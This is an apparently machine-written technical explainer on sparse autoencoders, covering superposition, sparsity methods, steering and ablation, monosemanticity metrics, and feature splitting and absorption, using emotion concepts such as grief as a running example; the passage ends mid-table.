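# Monosemantic features in sparse autoencoders, and whether one feature can represent an emotion concept

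## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It may have thousands or millions of units, called features, but only a few are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one coherent concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script.

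It is harder to say whether a single feature can represent an emotion than whether one can represent a bridge. Grief appears in faces, words, events and memories, and it overlaps with regret and loneliness, so it is an open question whether any single feature could represent the concept. This question is about what a model represents, not whether it feels anything. The answer depends on what a feature is, which is a fairly simple piece of arithmetic.

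### Concepts as directions, and superposition

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, from its input. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A language model's activations contain thousands of numbers, but they can be treated as points in a space in the same way. Much research on these models' internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the more of the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a result on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The paper also gives the practical reason that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

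The idea that each feature corresponds to a single direction remains an assumption, and it may not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which language models arrange days and months in a circle within a plane, a shape that no single direction captures. Researchers still dispute that interpretation, because several correlated concepts that each have a single direction can also form a circle when compressed into one layer.

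A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a useful model needs far more than *n* concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

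An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows how this can work. Shi and colleagues place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, say A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only concept A is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We read the concepts back by taking the dot product of the activation with each arrow, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 2 for A, −1 for B and −1 for C. The negative numbers are interference from the overlap between the arrows. ReLU, a rule that turns every negative number into zero, removes them and makes the recovery exact here.

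If A and B are both present with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it finds the right concepts but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can tell this case from an input with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network two dimensions to store five concepts of differing importance. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Large models have much more room, because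 the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But these experiments used synthetic data and tiny networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

### From activation to features and back

If a network does store sparse concepts as overlapping directions, one can try to recover those directions from its activations by sparse dictionary learning. The technique goes back at least to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues applied it to a language model in 2021. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* made the sparse autoencoder the standard tool for it. In the latter paper, Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over more powerful methods partly because those might find structure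 that the network itself cannot use.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature *i*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of encoder weights, as long as the activation, and bᵢ is a single number, the bias, which is usually there to hold weak responses down. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It gives each feature a direction dᵢ, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds everything up with a constant c:

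x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

The number of features is the dictionary width, and it normally exceeds the length of the activation many times over. With that many features and no restriction, rebuilding would be easy and would teach nobody anything. So training minimises a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error and a charge for activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The sum in brackets is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how heavily it weighs.

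Here is an invented example of all the steps, using a three-number activation and four features. Let x = (5, 4, 0.5), every bias be −0.5, c be zero and λ be 1. The concept names are only there to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Feature | Encoder weights | eᵢ · x | Strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sadness | (1, −0.75, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| funerals | (0, 1.25, 0) | 5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
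| football | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| cookery | (0, 0, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, −1) |

Two features are active, so the decoder adds 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) and 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to get (4.2, 3.6, 0). This differs from the original by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, so the squared error is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 1.05. The penalty is 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, and the loss is 7.05. Training repeats this over many activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues) and adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to lower the loss. People or language models name the features after training, usually from the top-activating examples, which are the inputs on which a feature is strongest.

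### Three ways to keep features sparse

The L1 penalty makes the learned strengths too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example, strengths of 2 and 5 would fit the activation best, with an error of only 0.25, but the penalty would be 7 and the loss 7.25, higher than before. A second problem is that halving the encoder's output and doubling the length of the decoder's directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each strength by the length of its direction before they apply the penalty.

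TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. With *k* = 2 and no biases, the example gives 2, 5, 0 and 0. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Under TopK, whether a feature stays active depends on the values of the other features. "Football" scores 0.5 here and is set to zero, but it would keep the same 0.5 on an input where fewer features scored higher. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more active features than a simple one.

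JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold θ of its own:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 1, the example again yields 2, 5, 0 and 0. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, so JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Training uses an L0 penalty, which depends on how many features are active but not on how strong they are. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared JumpReLU with TopK on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as well. But human and automated raters found randomly chosen features about equally interpretable under either rule, so better reconstruction does not by itself make features easier to interpret.

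Sparse autoencoders do not fully reconstruct a large model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were active on none of 10 million sample tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the reconstructions left out a good deal that GPT-4 was using.

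### Strength, encoder weights and decoder direction

People use "the feature" to mean three different things. One is its strength on a given input, such as the 1.5 for sadness. Another is its encoder weights, which determine what triggers it. The third is its decoder direction, which it adds, or "writes", to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the strength measures how much of a feature an input uses, and the decoder direction specifies what the feature represents.

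A feature's encoder weights and decoder direction can differ, as they do in this example. The sadness and funerals directions overlap because the funerals direction has a component of 0.6 along the sadness direction, (1, 0, 0). An encoder that only measured the activation along the sadness direction would get 5 for this input, but 3 of that comes from funerals. The encoder weight of −0.75 subtracts that 3, leaving 2. The strength of a feature and the projection of an activation onto the feature's decoder direction are therefore different measurements, and one can be high while the other is low.

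A label written from top-activating examples describes what triggers a feature, so it is only a guess about what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Even a label that fits both doesn't prove that the network itself contains a matching unit. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the network itself represents.

### Steering, ablation and the logit lens

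Three techniques test the writing side. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activation, lets the rest of the network run, and looks at how the output changes. To steer with a feature, one sets its strength to a chosen value s:

x′ = x + (s − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Raising the sadness feature from 1.5 to 10 adds 8.5 × (1, 0, 0) and turns (5, 4, 0.5) into (13.5, 4, 0.5). Because the sadness and funerals directions overlap, a later layer that measures along the funerals direction will get a value 5.1 higher, even though nobody changed the funerals feature.

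In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence of what the feature's direction does when strongly amplified, but weaker evidence of the feature's role in ordinary use, where its activation is far lower.

In ablation, which stays closer to ordinary use, the researcher sets a feature to zero on an input where it is active and checks how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues did this with a feature for Arabic script. They ran a text up to the layer in question, computed the features, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse, while its prediction of a full stop, which other scripts share, improved. A small effect is harder to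 interpret, because other features that carry the same information may make up for the missing one.

The logit lens needs no input text. A language model's output weights give every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes that entry more likely as the next word. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by these weights shows which words the direction promotes and which it suppresses. Bricken and colleagues call the resulting numbers logit weights. For the Arabic feature, nearly all of them were around zero, while a small separate group of Arabic characters had much higher values. Their model had a single layer, so the path from feature to output was almost a straight multiplication. In a deep model, later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output, so the list is a less reliable guide to the feature's effect. The list can also overstate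 a feature's importance, for example if the feature is active only where other features have already made those words very unlikely. Ablation can detect this, and for the Arabic feature it confirmed the list.

### What counts as an input

In a language model, the autoencoder processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a separate activation at every position, and that activation also reflects the preceding text, so a feature can be active on a word that looks neutral by itself. A feature's activity can also depend on position. When the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is typically active only on the last one. Measuring a feature's strength on a whole sentence therefore requires choosing between the average, the maximum and the value at one particular token.

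The method also works on image encoders, which turn a picture into lists of numbers. CLIP, a widely used encoder, was trained on pictures paired with captions. It cuts an image into patches and computes one list (an embedding) for each patch and another that summarises the whole image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains most of its autoencoders on the summary embedding, so each photograph is one input with one set of feature strengths. For steering, it sets the chosen feature to the same value in every patch and passes the result to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's answers then include the concept or leave it out. Text and images can share features. Templeton and colleagues trained only on text, but their bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge.

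The choice between patches and the summary embedding matters when naming a feature. If a feature activates strongly on the summary embedding of an image of a man speaking at a lectern, we can't tell from the activation alone whether his face, his suit, the lectern or the crowd caused it.

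## What it means for a feature to have one meaning, and how that is measured

Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's loss measures meaning, so the usual training objectives promote monosemanticity only indirectly, as *MonoLoss* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as one concept and check after training whether a given feature responds to just one.

### One concept per feature, one feature per concept

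Zhang and Wang distinguish monosemanticity, which requires that each feature represent only one concept, from non-redundancy, which requires that each concept have only one feature. The two are easy to confuse because a phrase like "the grief feature" implies both that the feature represents only grief and that no other feature represents it.

Each feature in a dictionary can have one meaning even when a single concept is split across several features. Suppose one feature is active on funerals in news reports and another on funerals in novels. Both are monosemantic, because each responds to something coherent, but the concept of a funeral has two features. A researcher who ablated the news feature and then tested the model on novels would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. Conversely, if the only funeral feature in a dictionary is also active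 on football, the concept has a single feature, but that feature is polysemantic.

Zhang and Wang found a real case of the first kind in a small language model, Pythia-160M. One feature was active in contexts with the word "the", and another in contexts with possessives such as "whose". In their sample the features were active 316 and 57 times, and both were active together only 7 times. Judged by what triggers them, they are different features. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, at positions where neither feature was active. Both additions made the same next word more likely, raising its logit by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. So the two features respond to different contexts and write nearly the same thing. Zhang and Wang call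 this pattern feature sharding. (Feature splitting and feature absorption also spread a concept over several features, in other ways.)

Such duplicates survive training because the loss does not penalise two features that have different triggers and the same decoder direction. Training does tend to merge features with the same encoder weights. These would be active on the same inputs with the same strengths, so a single feature whose direction was the sum of theirs would contribute the same to the reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty. Zhang and Wang therefore measure redundancy on the decoder directions. As a check, they compared the written explanations of pairs of features and found that features with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations (a moderate rank correlation of 0.42).

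### What counts as one concept

Whether a feature counts as monosemantic can depend on our list of concepts as well as on the feature's behaviour. Suppose a feature is active on four pictures: soldiers carrying a coffin, mourners in a church, a child beside a dead pet, and a man clearing out his late brother's flat. The feature is monosemantic if "loss" counts as one concept, and polysemantic if our list contains "funerals" and "pets" but not "loss".

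A feature that is active only on the soldiers, labeled "military pallbearers", is monosemantic at any of these levels of detail, because every picture of military pallbearers also shows a funeral and a loss. But it is inactive on most losses, so it can't be the model's feature for loss. Narrow features easily pass a test of monosemanticity, even if they don't cover the broad concept a researcher may have been looking for.

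Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. The dictionary width, or number of features, has to suit that level. If there are fewer features than concepts, some concepts have no feature or some features cover several concepts. If there are more, some features are dead or several share a concept. A width that suits a concept as broad as "loss" will be much too small for one as specific as "military pallbearers".

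From this they derive five criteria for a dictionary as a whole.

| Criterion | What it requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each feature represents one concept | An active feature does not tell us which concept is present |
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has one feature | Several features share the credit for one concept |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Explanations leave concepts out |
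| No dead features | Every feature is active on some inputs | Part of the dictionary does nothing |
| Sparsity on each input | Few features are active at once | An explanation may run to a thousand terms |

Standard measurements exist for the last three: reconstruction error, the number of features that are never active, and the average number active at once. Monosemanticity is harder to measure because it requires judging what a feature means.

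### Automated interpretation

People can judge a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly, as human raters did for Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but they can't do this for a dictionary of several million features. Automated interpretation uses language models instead, in a procedure that Zhang and Wang trace to Bills and colleagues in 2023. One model, the explainer, reads a few inputs that strongly activate the feature and writes a label. Another model, the judge, uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on new inputs. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

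A good score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity on inputs the explainer never saw, which is evidence that a merely plausible label lacks. But a feature with a good score can still represent more than one concept. If a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, the label "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict it perfectly. The score also doesn't test the decoder direction. A bad score can result from a poor label or a weak judge as easily as from a polysemantic feature. Zhang and Wang concede that every score of this kind, including their own, depends on how well the judging model understands the concept.

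The form of the judge's task also affects the result. In one common version, which Zhang and Wang attribute to Paulo and colleagues, the judge only decides whether the feature is active on an input. Suppose the Socrates and Los Angeles feature is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of new inputs will probably mention neither, so a judge with the incomplete label "Socrates" answers "inactive" every time and gets a perfect score. If a feature is active almost everywhere, the sample will probably contain no inactive cases, which are needed to detect a label that is too broad.

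Asking for the feature's strength instead of a yes or no avoids this problem but introduces another. Bills and colleagues divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum into equal intervals, for example ten, and ask which interval the strength falls in. Suppose a feature usually has strengths between 1 and 4 but once reached 50. Each of the ten intervals is then 5 wide, and nearly all the inputs fall into the lowest one. A label that confused strong cases with weak ones would score almost as well as one that distinguished them.

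Zhang and Wang's alternative is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). They sort each feature's inputs into low, medium and high groups by how strongly they activate it, using that feature's own distribution. In each question, a judge who knows the feature only by its label ranks three inputs, one from each group. The feature's score is the share of questions in which the judge gets the whole order right. Three inputs have six possible orders, so guessing would give about 17%.

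They tested this on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct label with one that swapped the high and medium cases. DAME gave the correct label the better score for all 80, and predicting intervals did so for 67. The yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22, because the swapped label gives the same yes-or-no answers as the correct one.

### The features that contribute most

The "dominance" in the name refers to a question about averages. A dictionary's overall score is usually the plain average over its features, so a feature that is hardly ever active counts as much as one that is active constantly. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of a feature on an input as its share of the total strength:

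dominance of feature *i* = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

In the earlier example, where sadness has a strength of 1.5 and funerals 4.5, the funerals feature has a dominance of 75% and the sadness feature 25%. Averaging a feature's dominance over many inputs gives a single number for that feature. Some features account for much more of the total strength than others. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active ones together made up a median of 7.8% of the total strength on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries.

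Zhang and Wang then divided each dictionary into four groups by dominance and scored over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders. The judge ranked the examples correctly in 61.8% of questions for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders. The gap was widest for BatchTopK and TopK, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points. There was no significant difference for JumpReLU or a related design called a gated autoencoder, but Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their settings for those two left too many features active at once.

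The gap remained on average each time Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they were active, allowed longer explanations, or swapped the explainer and judge models. These checks address the objection that dominant features could be harder to describe in a sentence because they are active more often and in more varied places. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, which removed the need for a language model to judge the features. In these autoencoders too, dominant features were less likely to be active for only one concept.

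Dominant features were also more redundant. Two features count as near-duplicates if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The most dominant quarter of features had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average active feature.

Dominant features are only 2.3 points less interpretable, and about a third of the autoencoders do not show this difference. Zhang and Wang describe these features as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures a feature's share of strength inside the autoencoder. A feature can have a large share and still change the output very little, and testing for this would require ablation. The finding does mean that a score averaged equally over a dictionary slightly overstates its interpretability, and that the most prominent feature on an input deserves more checking than an average one.

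### Measuring how similar the strongest pictures are

Researchers can test whether a feature has one meaning without labeling it when the inputs are images. If the images that activate the feature resemble one another, it probably responds to one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, measures this resemblance with the MonoSemanticity score.

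The calculation starts with a large and varied set of pictures. A separate image encoder, which is not the model under study, computes an embedding for each picture, and the cosine similarity sₙₘ of two embeddings measures how alike pictures *n* and *m* are. Next come the strengths of the feature on all the pictures, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Write ãₙ for the rescaled strength on picture *n*. Each pair of pictures gets a weight equal to the product of its two strengths,

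wₙₘ = ãₙ × ãₘ

and the score is the weighted average of the similarities:

MS = (sum of wₙₘ × sₙₘ over all pairs) / (sum of wₙₘ over all pairs)

For example, a feature might have strengths of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of koalas and 0 on a picture of a bus. Suppose the koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bus picture. The pair of koalas has a weight of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and both pairs with the bus have a weight of 0, so the score is (0.8 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.9. If the feature had a strength of 0.5 on the bus, the three weights would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score would be (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7, or about 0.48.

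An earlier preprint of the paper uses a different formula, which divides by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs among N pictures. With the same three pictures, this gives 2 × 0.72 / 6 = 0.24. Adding a fourth picture on which the feature is inactive would halve the score to 0.12, although the feature has not changed. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every picture, so its score under this formula would always be close to zero. Both versions of the paper report scores up to 1.00, which only division by the total weight can produce.

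To see whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues ran a study on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids of 16 pictures, the strongest examples for two units, and answered: "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The units included original neurons of CLIP and features from three autoencoders. Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority picked the unit with the higher score 82.8% of the time, assuming that all gaps in score up to 0.9 are equally common. (The preprint gave 79.0%.) Agreement rose from 56.6%, barely above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

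Real features seldom differ by that much. In one of the better dictionaries, the average score was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random features typically differ by about 0.2. For gaps of that size, people's judgments matched the score roughly two times in three. The score is therefore useful for telling a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but unreliable for ranking features in the middle.

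### What the MonoSemanticity scores depend on

Pach and colleagues report that the best feature in every dictionary they trained on CLIP scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best original neuron scored 0.01. This comparison overstates the difference. In the preprint's appendix, the original neurons averaged 0.0135, with little variation between neurons, but the same neurons averaged 0.48 when a different outside encoder measured the similarity. The probable reason is that an original neuron has some value on every picture, so after rescaling, most pictures get a middling weight and the score is close to the similarity of any two random pictures. The score then reflects the outside encoder much more than the neuron. Autoencoder features scored higher than the original neurons with both encoders, but the gap was smaller with the second, at about 0.6 against 0.48 in the later layers.

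A very wide dictionary can also easily produce a top score by accident. If a feature is active on just two pictures, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-identical photographs would give it about 1.00. The best score rose to 1.00 in the widest dictionaries, which had 64 features for each number in the activation. But scores across the whole dictionary improved only up to about four features per number and then fell.

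Sparsity also involves a trade-off between how coherent the features are and how much of the activation they reconstruct. When Pach and colleagues allowed one active feature per picture, the average score was 0.37, but the reconstruction accounted for only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active features, the reconstruction accounted for 74.9%, but the average score dropped to 0.07.

For broad concepts, the most important influence on a feature's score is its level of detail. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by biological classification. They used the Matryoshka design, which trains the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on. The first group therefore tends to learn broad features and the last group narrow ones. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group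 to 0.24 in the last, and the highest score rose from 0.11 to 0.76.

The formula gives a feature for mammals a lower score than a feature for koalas, even if the mammal feature makes no errors, because photographs of different mammals look less alike than photographs of one species. Pictures of an emotion are at least as varied. A feature that was active on every picture of grief and on nothing else would have to cover faces, graves and empty rooms, and it could easily score below a feature for military pallbearers. A feature with a low score may therefore still represent a broad concept.

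The score is also a poor guide to how steering with a feature changes a model's output. When Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA with a feature that responded to golden retrievers, the output could be about dogs of any kind. Some other features had no clear steering effect.

### Comparing pictures by the features they share

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, set out to measure monosemanticity without an outside encoder, because the choice of encoder can change the scores so much. They first showed that some encoders' embeddings bunch together, so that even unrelated pictures have a fairly high cosine similarity. The average similarity of two pictures was 0.07 in DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, and 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, which also learned from text. MonoSemanticity scores rose in the same order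 when these models were used as the outside encoder, so a higher score with CLIP doesn't show that the features are more coherent.

Their replacement, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of similarity, in which two things are similar if they share many properties and differ in few. Here the properties of a picture are the autoencoder features active on it. A feature counts as active if its strength exceeds its own average in training, and above that threshold the strength no longer matters. For two pictures with sets of active features A and B, the similarity is

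T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

The bars around a set mean the number of features in it. A ∩ B is the set of features that both pictures have, A \ B the set that only the first has, and B \ A the set that only the second has. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the formula gives the number of shared features divided by the number found in at least one of the two pictures. To score a feature, they take the pictures on which it is active, draw up to 1,000 random pairs, and average the similarity between the pictures in each pair.

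Suppose we are scoring a feature for wings that is active on two pictures of birds. The first picture also activates features for beaks, feathers and sky, and the second activates features for beaks, feathers and branches. The pictures share three features, including wings, and each has one of its own, so their similarity is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. If the wings feature were polysemantic and also active on a guitar, the guitar picture might activate features for strings, hands and a stage. It would share only the wings feature with the first bird picture, so their similarity would be 1 / (1 + 3 + 3), or about 0.14.

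The two scores agree more closely for some models than for others. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the scores' correlation across features exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if bunched embeddings distort the older score, but it does not prove that the new score is right where the two disagree.

Filus and Pokuciński therefore tested how useful the features are for classification. They trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from the autoencoder's features, set the most important features for one kind to zero, and recorded how far accuracy on that kind fell. Removing a few features should reduce accuracy more in a dictionary whose features are coherent. For CLIP, with four features removed, the correlation between a dictionary's average score and the drop in accuracy was 0.86 for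 the Tversky score and 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. For BLIP2 the correlations were 0.62 and 0.75, and for DINOv3 they were practically equal. Each correlation covers only 18 dictionaries and is based on dictionary averages, so it gives little evidence about whether to trust a particular feature's score.

Removing the outside encoder also makes the measurement somewhat circular, because a feature's coherence is now measured against the other features in the same dictionary. If those are poor, so is the measurement. The method also relies on concepts having a typical setting, as wings occur with beaks and feathers, which is why Filus and Pokuciński recommend it especially for natural photographs. An emotion concept may have no typical setting. Grief at a graveside and grief over a letter would share few features, so a feature that correctly covered both would probably score low on this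 measure too.

### Similar pictures, several possible labels

Class labels give an independent check on similarity. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) computed the MonoSemanticity score and a measure they call class purity for a set of autoencoders. Class purity is the share of the images that activate a feature that belong to the ImageNet class on which the feature is active most often.

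Changing the training to make features more selective raised both the average score and purity. For CLIP with 32 active features, the average score rose from 0.498 to 0.526 and purity from 22.0% to 27.8%. The two measures ranked the models differently. Features trained on CLIP responded to more similar pictures than those trained on an image classifier, with an average score of 0.498 against 0.346, but they kept slightly less closely to one class, with a purity of 22.0% against 24.4%. If purity counts strong examples more heavily, the classifier's lead grows to 41.7% against 29.0%.

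Purity is also biased by how detailed the labels are. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so a feature that is active on all dogs and nothing else would get a low purity. Purity also requires labels for the right concept. ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of animal and object, so they can be used to show that a feature is specific to koalas, but not that it is specific to joy.

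More and better similarity measurements would not remove this last difficulty. For example, a feature's strongest examples might all be wedding photographs, with a couple, a white dress, flowers and smiling guests. The pictures look alike, so the MonoSemanticity score is high. The same other features are active in them, so the Tversky score is high too. People comparing this grid of pictures with another would say that it is focused on the same thing, but nobody in the user study had to name that thing. "Weddings", "formal dress", "celebration", "love" and "joy" all describe every picture in the grid. Neither formula includes these labels, so neither score can be used to choose between them.

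Automated interpretation uses the label, and it can distinguish "joy" from "wedding" if the new inputs include some that fit only one of them, such as a cheering football crowd or a couple looking miserable at their own wedding. DAME's questions cover low, medium and high strengths, but that alone does not guarantee that any of them includes such a case. If weddings and joy nearly always occur together in the sample, a judge will predict the feature about equally well from either label.

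## Why one concept is often spread over several features

A sparse autoencoder often achieves a lower loss by spreading a concept over several features than by representing it with one. Emotions are likely to be spread this way because broad emotions contain narrower ones, as sadness contains grief, and because the same emotion occurs in many different settings.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. The narrowest, with 512 features, had a single feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. The researchers called this feature splitting.

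Some splits reflect differences in what the model predicts. In the narrowest dictionary, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing promoted general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 features had a version for machine learning texts, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier". These features promote different words, unlike the sharded pair that Zhang and Wang found, which had different triggers but nearly the same effects.

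Templeton and colleagues also saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Larger dictionaries also added features for new concepts. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake features, while the smallest had nothing similar in that neighbourhood. But even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

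Whether a concept got its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A combination of features can still identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together specify New York City.

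In these two papers, wider dictionaries had finer features and better coverage, but neither paper shows that splitting makes features more monosemantic. Both use interpretability ratings to compare features with single neurons, not narrow dictionaries with wide ones. A feature that responds to everything about San Francisco is no less monosemantic than eleven features that each respond to part of it.

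*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on tasks such as detecting a concept or removing it. Standard designs often did worse on these tasks as they grew, even though wider dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately.

One concept is often spread over several features because a wide dictionary can use fewer active features by dropping general ones. Bussmann and colleagues use the example of punctuation. Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of a punctuation direction and a comma direction. A narrow dictionary doesn't have room for a feature for every punctuation mark, so a general punctuation feature is useful. A wide dictionary can have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and the decoder direction of each can include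 the punctuation direction. A comma then needs one active feature instead of two, and the general feature is no longer needed.

After such a split, the dictionary has no feature for punctuation, although the language model may well use that concept. The punctuation direction remains as a component of every narrow feature's decoder direction. Similarly, a dictionary might have features for grief, loneliness and disappointment but none for sadness. Someone who searched it for a sadness feature could wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of sadness.

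### Feature absorption

A general feature can also remain but stop responding to some instances of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and showed how the sparsity penalty causes it when one concept implies another.

Suppose grief always implies sadness. Let (1, 0) be the direction for sadness and (0, 1) the direction for whatever distinguishes grief from other sadness. A sad text without grief then has the activation (1, 0), and a text about grief has (1, 1). Out of 100 texts, let 15 be sad without grief, 5 be about grief and 80 be neither. Here are two ways to represent them with two features:

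| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness feature, encoder weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sadness feature, decoder direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Grief feature, encoder weights | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Grief feature, decoder direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strengths on a sad text without grief | sadness 1, grief 0 | sadness 1, grief 0 |
| Strengths on a text about grief | sadness 1, grief 1 | sadness 0, grief 1 |
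| Total strength over the 100 texts | 25 | 20 |

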